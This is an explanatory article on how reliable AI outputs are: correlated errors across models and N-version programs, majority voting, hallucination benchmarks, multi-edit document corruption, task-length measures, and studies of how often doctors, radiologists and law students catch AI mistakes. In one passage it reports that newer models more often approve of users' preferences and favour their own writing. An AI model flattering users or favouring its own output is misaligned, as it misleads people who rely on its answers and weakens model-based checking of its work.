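That number is hard to establish when errors are rare. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail about once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, two would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If two actually failed together once in ten million hours, engineers could run the programs for 100 years and probably see no joint failure. They might conclude that the programs were independent and overestimate the combined system's reliability by a factor of several hundred.

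### Programs written independently

Software engineers tested the independence assumption long before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system uses the majority output. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students weren't allowed to discuss the project, and each program had to pass 200 tests before entering the experiment.

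Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program. Six of the students' programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts the number expected from independent failures at about 127. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

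About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used. More than one student forgot that three points can lie on a line, with the middle point as the vertex of a 180-degree angle. The specification was clear on these points, so some parts of the problem were probably hard in ways that misled many people.

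The experiment was limited because it covered one small problem and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming criticised it, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing the work. Knight and Leveson claimed only that voting might improve reliability less than the independence assumption predicts, not that it was useless.

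Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. They used the original specification and 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, 48 of which produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Out of a million inputs, two or more programs failed on 429, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the failing programs drew the circle that passes through three points, when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. Switching to another company's tool or another programming language often made no difference, and many pairs of programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

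Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs and found that voting still cut the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The improvement looks less impressive given that one program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the single-program average. Voting protects well against a single bad program, but it did much less about the shared mistake, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

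### Correlated errors among language models

Language models share errors too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the multiple-choice answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, when both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong options. On the other, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

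Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and design. Buying a second leading model from a different vendor may therefore provide less protection than it seems to. Some of the agreement could come from mistakes in the answer key, since accurate models will tend to agree on the right answer even when the key marks it wrong.

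*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* found even stronger agreement in a professional subject.

The benchmark (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote couldn't identify which one. An unweighted vote also counts weak and strong models equally, so a firm that already knows which model is best could get less accurate answers by adding others.

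AI models' forecasting errors are also correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, but that applies to people as well.

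### Models that check other models

Asking a second model to check the first has the same problem, because a checker can't flag a mistake it would make itself. Kim and colleagues tested this by using one model's answers as the key for marking the others. The judge overrated weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. Models from the judge's own company often benefited most. The judge underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had missed.

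Having a model check its own work is weaker still. Liu and colleagues argue that such checks measure the model's internal state, not whether its answer is true. If a model has learned a false statement in training, it may repeat it in every run, and the consistency will look like confidence. They cite research in which models' reasoning often got worse when the models tried to correct it without outside help.

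An AI checker can still be worth using. If the first model is wrong on 5% of claims and the checker catches 60% of those errors, a person who fixes the flagged claims is left with a 2% error rate. Reducing the rate to one in 10,000 would require the checker to catch 99.8% of the errors. A firm can estimate the catch rate by giving the checker documents with known errors, as long as those errors resemble the first model's own. It should also count false alarms, since people may stop reading warnings that are usually wrong.

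Shared errors matter less when the checker has evidence that the first model lacked. A program that looks up each cited case in a court database doesn't rely on what either model learned in training. It will catch a fabricated case even if every model would have classified it as real, but it won't catch a real case that is described incorrectly.

### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting with GPT-4.1 mini, a small and fairly cheap model, to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks without a mistake. The player has to move a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

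Their system, MAKER, makes a fresh request to the model for each move. The request contains the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The system then does the following:

1. It collects several answers to the same request.
2. It discards any answer that is unusually long or in the wrong format, because such answers are more likely to be wrong.
3. It counts identical answers as votes, and keeps asking until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
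4. It makes that move and passes the new position to the next request.

If each vote is right with probability *p* and there is only one possible wrong answer, the right answer gets *k* votes ahead first with probability *p*ᵏ/(*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ). The table applies this formula to all 1,048,575 moves.

| Lead required | Chance of no errors, if 1 vote in 1,000 is wrong | Chance of no errors, if 1 vote in 100 is wrong |
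| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 vote | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 2 votes | 35% | Practically zero |
| 3 votes | 99.9% | 34% |
| 4 votes | Over 99.99% | 98.9% |

One extra vote can raise the chance of success from near zero to near one, and the required lead in votes grows only slowly as the task gets longer. But the formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model is right more often than wrong on every step. If the model is more likely to give a particular wrong answer than the right one on even one step, more voting makes failure more likely.

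The puzzle suits these assumptions unusually well.

| In the puzzle | In a legal memo |
| --- | --- |
| The researchers supplied a strategy that always works | Working out the strategy is much of the job |
| Each move depends only on the position and the previous move | A sentence can depend on anything in the case file |
| Each move has one right answer, so the system can count matching votes | Two good paragraphs rarely match word for word |
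| The researchers could calculate the right moves and measure the model's error rate beforehand | Finding the right answer may take hours of research |
| Different runs rarely failed on the same move | Runs can share a false belief about the law |

Meyerson and colleagues checked the last of these for the puzzle. They ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, and it got none of them wrong both times. In the full run, a few moves were much harder than the rest for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding long and badly formatted answers left fewer moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, so discarding them may have been essential.

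A short conventional program can also solve the puzzle without errors. Meyerson and colleagues accept this and say they aimed to test whether language models can reliably carry out a long series of instructions. They treat deciding what the instructions should be as a separate ability, which requires insight, and leave it to future work. Some professional work consists of small steps with one right answer, such as copying figures from invoices into a ledger. Voting might work well there if the answers being voted on didn't contain the same errors on hard-to-read invoices.

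By the rule of three, a million correct moves in a row put the error rate per move, after voting, below about three in a million, if errors on different moves are independent. But the whole task was run only once, and one success on its own rules out only failure rates above 95%.

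## Tests of AI systems on questions and professional tasks

Testers estimate an AI system's error rate by giving it questions with known answers, or tasks whose results they can check, and counting the mistakes. Published "hallucination rates" for leading models of 2026 range from 4% to 86%, and both figures come from versions of the same test.

### What a hallucination rate is a share of

AA-Omniscience is a test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its 6,000 questions, which come from academic and industry sources and cover 42 topics in areas such as law, health and business. Models must answer from their training, without looking anything up. A correct answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and declining to answer scores zero, so the net score runs from −100 to 100. In the first results,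 published in November 2025 (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*), the best models scored only slightly above zero, and all but three of the models tested gave more wrong answers than right ones.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first on it, with a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, although Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate.

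Artificial Analysis calculates both percentages from the questions a model failed to answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only in part. The rate is the share of these questions that the model answered wrongly, not the share of all its answers that were wrong. It therefore measures how often a model that doesn't know the answer gives a wrong one anyway. The table uses the published scores to work out the other rates for 1,000 questions, comparing Carbon with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had the most correct answers. The figures are approximate and assume that partial answers score zero.

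| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 585 | 680 |
| Wrong answers | 45 | 220 |
| Partial or no answer | 370 | 100 |
| Net score | 54 | 46 |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 4.5% | 22% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly (the "hallucination rate") | 11% | 69% |
| Wrong answers as a share of right and wrong answers | 7% | 24% |

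The last row is the most useful for a professional deciding whether to believe an answer. Claude answered 95 more questions correctly than Carbon but also gave almost five times as many wrong answers. Carbon is the better choice for someone who can look up whatever the model declines to answer.

A model with a low hallucination rate can still lack knowledge. Argon's net score was below the top three, which means it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. By contrast, The Decoder reports that on the original version, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, at 57%, but a hallucination rate of 86%. At those rates, it would answer about 370 of 1,000 questions wrongly and give a partial answer or none to only about 60.

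The scoring is also lenient by professional standards. Under the scheme that Kalai and colleagues proposed, a one-point penalty corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%, so a model scores best by answering whenever it estimates that it is more likely to be right than wrong. Few lawyers would want an associate to use that threshold. But the questions are deliberately hard, and a model that gets 7% of its answers wrong here should do better on routine ones.

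### Claims that come with a source

Professionals usually want longer answers with sources, and they ask follow-up questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of use with 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and every question includes an instruction to cite sources.

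For the three subjects other than programming, an automated judge checks a sample of up to five claims from each answer:

1. It searches the web for evidence on the claim, in up to five rounds, and reads full documents where it needs to, including PDFs.
2. It decides whether the cited source exists and the citation's details are correct.
3. It decides whether the source supports what the claim says.

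A claim that fails either of the last two steps counts as a hallucination. For programming, the judge checks the whole answer for software packages or functions that don't exist, and fails the answer if it finds one. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.5, which had the lowest average hallucination rate when it could search the web.

| Subject | Unit | Hallucination rate without search | With search |
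| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal cases | Claim | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research questions | Claim | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | Claim | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | Answer | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | Mixed | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Web search halved Claude's average error rate, but it reduced errors much less on legal cases and slightly increased them on programming. For GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode, search lowered the average error rate from 53.8% to 38.2% but slightly increased errors on legal cases.

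Search eliminated most false references, but many claims still lacked support in their sources. On research questions, the share of Claude's claims with a false or incorrect reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0% with search, and the share whose content the source didn't support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. In one example, a model's answer cited a real paper about a set of test questions for the claim that they covered "time-sensitive knowledge", but the paper requires questions whose answers don't change over time.

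The test counts a claim as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't support it, even if the claim is true, so these rates don't mean that 30% of Claude's statements were false. An unsupported citation is still a defect in a legal brief, but it may matter less to a reader who only wants the facts. The judge also makes mistakes. On a sample of about 120 research claims, it agreed with two human annotators' joint verdict on content 87.9% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. The annotators needed about ten hours to check answers to ten questions.

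Fan and colleagues also found that between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer came up again later in the conversation. In the subjects with citations, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on, probably because the model uses its own earlier answers as background. In programming, the rates fell because the follow-up questions tended to get narrower.

In a smaller experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models about invented artworks and papers, and about real ones that few people have heard of. The models often declined to answer about the invented items but guessed about the obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a real item leaves some trace in the training text, so a guess has some chance of being right. The results suggest that asking about a fake legal case is a poor way for a lawyer to test a model, because a model that correctly refuses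 to discuss the fake case may still invent details of an obscure real one.

### The same question, asked repeatedly

In most tests, a model answers each question once, so the results can't distinguish a model that always answers correctly from one that was lucky. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam tests consistency on easy questions by having a model answer each one many times and giving credit only if it is right every time. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that Google DeepMind released the exam on 24 November 2026 and that it covers school arithmetic, basic reading comprehension and simple logic puzzles.

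The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, got 92.4%. When a question counted as correct if any attempt at it was right, the top twelve models scored between 99.3% and 100%. So the leading models could answer nearly all of the questions, but not reliably.

The 92.4% can't be converted directly into an error rate per answer. Suppose, for illustration, that the exam asked each question ten times. If the model gave one wrong answer on each of the 7.6% of questions it failed, 0.76% of its answers would be wrong. If it gave nine wrong answers on each of those questions, the rate would be 6.8%. Voting among repeated runs would correct nearly all the errors in the first case but raise the error rate in the second.

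Easy questions are a small part of professional work, and Rojas notes that the exam provides little evidence of how AI performs on messy research or long programming tasks. Performance on easy questions still matters when deciding whether to rely on AI, because a reviewer with limited time will naturally check the hard parts of a document and may not check a simple sum.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, studied consistency over a longer period. According to TRT Haber, a Turkish news outlet, Full Fact put the same 22 questions to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. The questions were about everyday public matters, such as whether people need identification to vote. If every daily run worked, the test produced about 7,700 answers.

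The chatbots were usually right and resisted well-known misinformation. The errors that Full Fact describes are mostly of kinds that a single round of questions could miss:

- **Outdated facts.** On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave a weekly payment for asylum seekers of £8.86, a rate that had changed to £9.95 in June 2025.
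- **Answers that changed from day to day.** Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several models correctly gave 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, on some days and 2022 on others.
- **Faulty inference.** Asked how many migrants had arrived by small boat in the first half of 2026, Gemini took the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals to get 12,210. The subtraction was right, but the answer still included the arrivals on 1 August.

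The last error would be particularly hard to spot because both of Gemini's inputs came from real counts and the result was close to the true figure. A reader would have to reconstruct the calculation to find the mistake. Chris Morris, who runs Full Fact, says the main problem is that the chatbots sound equally confident whether an answer is correct, outdated or about something that hasn't happened yet. TRT Haber's account gives no overall error rate, so the study is better evidence of the kinds of errors chatbots make than of how often they make them.

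### Twenty edits to one document

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested how well documents survive when an AI system edits them many times and no one checks them after each step. Their test, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 fields, from accounting to music notation, and uses real documents of roughly 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (word fragments).

Checking thousands of edited documents by hand would have cost too much, so the researchers at Microsoft used pairs of edits that should cancel out:

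1. They give the model a document and an instruction. For an accounting ledger, it might be to split the entries into separate files by type of expense.
2. In a new session, they give the model the result and the opposite instruction, in this case to merge the files back into one ledger in date order.
3. A program compares the result with the original. It ignores harmless differences, such as 0.2 kg of butter in place of 200 g, but penalises changes in meaning, such as 800 g.
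4. They repeat this with other pairs of edits until the model has made 20 edits.

A perfect model would return the original document and score 100. These are the average scores for the three best models and, for comparison, an older one.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
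| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The top three models lost about 25% of the content on average, and the average loss across all 19 models was about half. Laban and colleagues called a model "ready" for a field if it scored at least 98 after 20 edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro met that standard in 11 of the 52 fields. Python programming was the only field where most models met it, and 17 of the 19 did.

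About 80% of the damage came from occasional severe failures, in which a single pair of edits lowered the document's score by at least 10 points, rather than from the small, steady losses that the averages suggest. Within 20 edits, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had at least one such failure, as did 55% of GPT-5.4's. Many documents therefore stayed largely intact while others were badly damaged, and a user who found the first few edits perfect could easily assume, wrongly, that later ones would be too.

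When the weaker models made errors, they mainly deleted content, whereas the leading models mainly changed it. A missing page may be obvious from the length of the file, but a wrong figure is hard to spot in a ledger that looks complete.

Scores were lower on longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of 10,000. Laban and colleagues also gave four models tools for reading and writing files and running code, and the models' scores fell by another 6 points on average. The models still wrote out most files themselves, though a short program can change one line without touching the rest. Using the tools also gave them more text to process.

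After the paper attracted attention, its authors published a clarification, Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It describes the experiment as a deliberate stress test that doesn't measure overall ability, task success or what users experience. It puts the loss for strong models at roughly 19% to 34%, and under 1% on average for Python. It adds that commercial products have checks and specialised tools that the experiment's simple set-up lacked.

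The clarification is fair about what the test measures, since hardly anyone splits a ledger and merges it again ten times in a row. But it gives no figures on how much the extra checks help, so it doesn't show that commercial products avoid the problem. The method can also miss errors. If a model converts a ledger to euros at the wrong exchange rate and converts it back at the same rate, the final ledger matches the original even though the euro figures were wrong.

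### How a stricter standard shortens the task

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. It records how long skilled people take to complete a range of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In METR's original task set, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people 4 hours and 49 minutes.

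Half is far too low for most professional purposes. At an 80% success rate, the length fell to 27 minutes.

A simple model predicts a much smaller drop. If the chance of failure is the same in every minute of a task, as it is for a radioactive atom's chance of decaying, then a model that succeeds on half of all 289-minute tasks will succeed on a task of *t* minutes with probability

(1/2)^(*t*/289).

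Setting this equal to 0.8 gives *t* = 289 × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 93 minutes. The measured figure is less than a third of that. The right-hand column below is calculated from METR's two figures for Claude, using the same type of curve as METR, which is logistic in the logarithm of task length.

| Success rate required | Task length if the failure rate is constant | Task length on a curve through METR's two figures |
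| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 93 min | 27 min |
| 90% | 44 min | 7 min |
| 99% | 4 min | 7 seconds |

The 90% and 99% figures are extrapolations, so the seven seconds is not a reliable estimate. But the measured drop from almost five hours to 27 minutes shows that length alone doesn't explain failure, probably partly because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. If some kinds of task suit the model and others don't, it will finish some very long ones and fail some very short ones. In that case, giving it shorter tasks helps less than a user might hope, and finding out which kinds it fails would help more.

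Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, and later models can complete much longer tasks. The comparison still matters because headlines about task length usually use the 50% figure. METR also scores each task as a whole, as either a success or a failure, so work that counts as a success has passed METR's checks but may still contain errors.

### Which faults go away

In late 2026, researchers tested whether 20 language models released since mid-2024 still showed 50 widely cited traits that scientific publications had described between late 2022 and late 2025. They reused the original prompts. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which summarises a report in *Nature*, says that nearly half of the traits had mostly disappeared from newer models. On average, they lasted about 16 months after publication.

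New models hardly ever cited academic sources that don't exist. This is probably the most useful finding for professionals, because so much of the discussion about AI errors has centred on invented references. But the newer models were also more likely to approve of a user's preferences, more inclined to favour their own writing over that of people and other models, and worse at producing random numbers. Their preference for their own writing is a problem for anyone who uses a model to check its own work.

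The analysis was published as a blog post and has not been peer reviewed. Its prompts had been public for some time, so developers may have trained their models to handle those prompts specifically. If so, a slightly different request might still produce the fault.

HalluHard measures reference errors differently, so its results don't necessarily contradict the finding about references. Without web search, 38.6% of Claude Opus 4.5's claims on HalluHard's research questions had a reference failure. Those failures include real works cited with incorrect details. The test also requires a source for every factual claim, and half of its research questions come from papers with few citations. Together, the results suggest that completely invented references have become rare on ordinary requests. References that are incorrect or don't support the claim still seem common when a model has to cite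 obscure work from memory. Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, says false references in published papers have increased since 2023, partly because many people still use older models.

### Errors in the tests themselves

Errors in a test's answer key limit how low an error rate the test can measure. Fan and colleagues cite an estimate that about 3% of the items in SimpleQA, a popular test of short factual questions, are faulty. If the key is wrong on 3% of questions, a model that knows every answer will score 97%. GPT-5 with web search scored 95.1%, so it's hard to tell how many of the answers marked wrong were actually wrong. Showing that a system makes only one error in 10,000 would require a far more accurate key.

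Harder questions tend to have less accurate answer keys because fewer people can check them. In June 2026, the research institute Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, its set of difficult mathematics problems, after fixing errors in 42% of the problems. Some of the errors may not have affected the answers, but the earlier scores came from a faulty test and were not exact measures of ability.

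Many tests of longer work have no answer key and use a language model as the judge. Laban and colleagues checked the scores GPT-5.4 gave as a judge against those of their own comparison programs. The generic methods they tried, including GPT-5.4, explained at most 25% of the variation in the programs' scores.

Published questions can also end up in a model's training data, which would inflate its score. Artificial Analysis keeps most of its AA-Omniscience questions private to prevent this. Across 86 models, average scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points, so leaked questions don't seem to have distorted the results.

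Outsiders can rarely make such comparisons for a developer's own tests. In September 2026, OpenAI published results from an internal hallucination test with GPT-6 Astra. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's technical documentation gave "barely any details about the evaluation" and left out even the number of questions. Without that number, readers can't work out how much of the result could be due to chance.

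Some newer tests come closer to the standard professionals need. The legal software company Harvey has a test with 120 private tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. In the version that Artificial Analysis runs, work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. This rule is much closer than an average score per claim to how a court would treat a brief. The score still depends on the judges finding the hallucination, and the test supplies the source documents, whereas a lawyer often has to work out which documents matter.

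Even a well-designed test goes out of date quickly. Laban and colleagues found that OpenAI's score on DELEGATE-52 rose from 14.7 with GPT-4o to 71.5 with GPT-5.4, and the versions they tested were only 16 months apart. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon about two weeks after Gemini 4 Argon, and at first offered it only to people working in cyber defence, so most professionals couldn't use the model with the best recall score. A firm that relies on its own tests has to repeat them whenever the vendor changes the model.

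## Experiments and surveys on whether people catch the errors

A test score measures an AI system's output before anyone has reviewed it. Most safeguards rely on a professional to find the mistakes, so the number of errors that reach a client or patient also depends on the reviewer. In experiments, people have caught roughly 20% to 80% of the errors, depending partly on their experience and on how the AI presented its answer.

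### Two rates

Appropriate reliance depends on two rates: the share of correct outputs that a reviewer accepts and the share of wrong ones that the reviewer rejects or corrects (the catch rate). Here is an invented example in which two people review the same 100 answers, 10 of which are wrong:

| | Reviewer who accepts everything | Suspicious reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers accepted | 90 of 90 (100%) | 72 of 90 (80%) |
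| Wrong answers caught | 0 of 10 (0%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Right decisions overall | 90% | 81% |
| Errors among accepted answers | 10 of 100 (10%) | 1 of 73 (1.4%) |

The first reviewer makes more right decisions without doing any work. Williams calls the catch rate the more critical of the two in law, which makes sense when a single false citation can discredit a brief. But the suspicious reviewer rejects 18 good answers, and redoing those could use up the time the AI saved.

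An Australian experiment shows that overall accuracy can easily hide how few errors people catch. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 American adults to judge 15 AI answers about three popular-science articles on threatened animals. The questions covered details such as where a study took place and what it found. The researchers made about 30% of the answers wrong by telling a language model to write plausible but incorrect ones. To help them judge, each person received either the full article, the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, or an explanation from a language model told to justify the answer.

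The study reports each group's overall accuracy and the share of answers it accepted. The last three columns below come from solving two equations, which assume that exactly 30% of each group's answers were wrong. If *a* is the share of correct answers accepted and *c* is the catch rate, then accuracy is 0.7*a* + 0.3*c*, and the share of all answers accepted is 0.7*a* + 0.3(1 − *c*).

| Help available | Overall accuracy | Seconds per answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Errors among accepted answers |
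| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full article | 85.7% | 46 | 91% | 74% | 11% |
| Three paragraphs | 83.1% | 33 | 84% | 81% | 9% |
| Model's explanation | 80.8% | 25 | 98% | 41% | 21% |

Chance could explain the differences in overall accuracy, but not how few errors the explanation group caught. Those participants accepted nearly every correct answer and missed most of the wrong ones, even though some explanations gave reasons why the answer was wrong. They were as confident in their judgements as the other groups.

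### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians had each completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

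Physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. For the physicians' first-choice diagnosis, it was 18 points. The flawed advice contained errors in only half of the cases, so if both groups did equally well on the other half, the gap on the cases with errors was about twice as large.

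Some of that gap may not be automation bias, because every physician had AI advice and the control group's higher score partly reflects the benefit of good advice. Showing that bad advice does harm requires comparing it with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated study in which 223 health professionals were significantly less accurate with wrong AI advice than unaided.

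Experience helps people catch AI errors, but only to a limited extent. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they thought came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

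| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when they came with an incorrect suggestion, supposedly from an AI. The experiment used no real AI product, so it measured how people respond to advice they believe is from a machine.

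### A trial in which doctors rejected most errors

Radiologists did much better in Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues' *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. The researchers gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each, with scans. Some worked without AI, and the rest had GPT-4's advice in one of three formats. GPT-4 made enough errors that the researchers didn't need to plant any.

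| Format of the advice | Model's diagnosis correct | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 63% to 80% for the first |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% |

The ranges separate cases where the model's explanation was correct from cases where it wasn't. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed over 90% of the correct diagnoses and rejected about 70% of the wrong ones. Their accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher than that of radiologists without AI.

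Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists spot errors, but the table supports this only weakly, since radiologists who saw little or no explanation rejected wrong diagnoses about as often. The evidence that the list of five did harm is stronger. They suggest that a list looks complete, so doctors stop thinking about what might be missing.

GPT-4 alone was still more accurate than any group of radiologists. Rejecting a wrong diagnosis doesn't supply the right one, and the radiologists also rejected some correct diagnoses. An earlier trial found a larger loss from correct answers going unused. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested 50 physicians with and without a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, those with the model scored 76% and those without it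 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so those who had it evidently didn't use much of its correct output.

### Errors left in law students' work

Law has fewer experiments. In Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues' *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2026), 127 law students each completed six realistic assignments, such as a client email and a legal memo. They did two without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview and two with Vincent AI, a legal research tool that bases its answers on legal sources.

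LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that students' finished work contained 11 hallucinations when they used o1-preview and 3 when they used Vincent. If every student finished, they used each tool on 254 pieces of work, so at most about 4% of the o1-preview work and 1% of the Vincent work contained any hallucinations. *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI* (Needham, 2025) says that students working without AI produced about as many hallucinations as those using Vincent.

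These numbers are encouraging, but they include only the errors that remained after review. The students using Vincent may have checked more carefully, or they may have had fewer errors to catch. Both tools improved quality on four of the six assignments, mainly by making the work clearer, better organised and more professional, but the evidence that they made it more accurate was mixed.

In a separate trial, about 100 law students at the University of Minnesota used AI to revise their own memos. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that weak memos got better and strong ones got worse. The students with strong memos may have accepted bad changes, but some of the decline would have happened anyway, because people who do unusually well on one attempt tend to do a bit worse on the next.

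### Why errors get through

Rare errors make checking tedious. Suppose checking a claim takes two minutes. If 30% of claims are wrong, as in the Australian experiment, a careful reviewer finds an error about every seven minutes. If 1% are wrong, finding one takes more than three hours on average. At the one-in-10,000 rate that a 100-claim report needs, it takes about 333 hours, or eight working weeks. Few people could stay alert for that long while finding so few errors, so reviewers may well check a more accurate AI system's work less carefully.

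None of these trials tested this directly by making errors rarer. But some evidence suggests that people become less careful with machines they have come to trust. *Black Box Warning*, a review of language models in infectious disease medicine, cites aviation research that concluded that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to use all the information they already have.

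Fluent writing may also hide weak reasoning. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but says that the studies it identified didn't test it. The other trials offer indirect support. When GPT-4's diagnosis was correct, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed the diagnosis 94% of the time if the reasoning was wrong and 91% if it was right. Either they didn't notice the faulty reasoning or they already knew that the diagnosis was correct. In the Australian experiment, the explanations did harm when answers summarised several points, which are harder to check and easier to make sound convincing, but did no measurable harm when answers were simple facts such as a study's location.

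Small errors are harder to catch than large ones. *EduPanel* (2026) tested whether experts could catch errors deliberately added to an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 29% of the ratings that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. Overall, they caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

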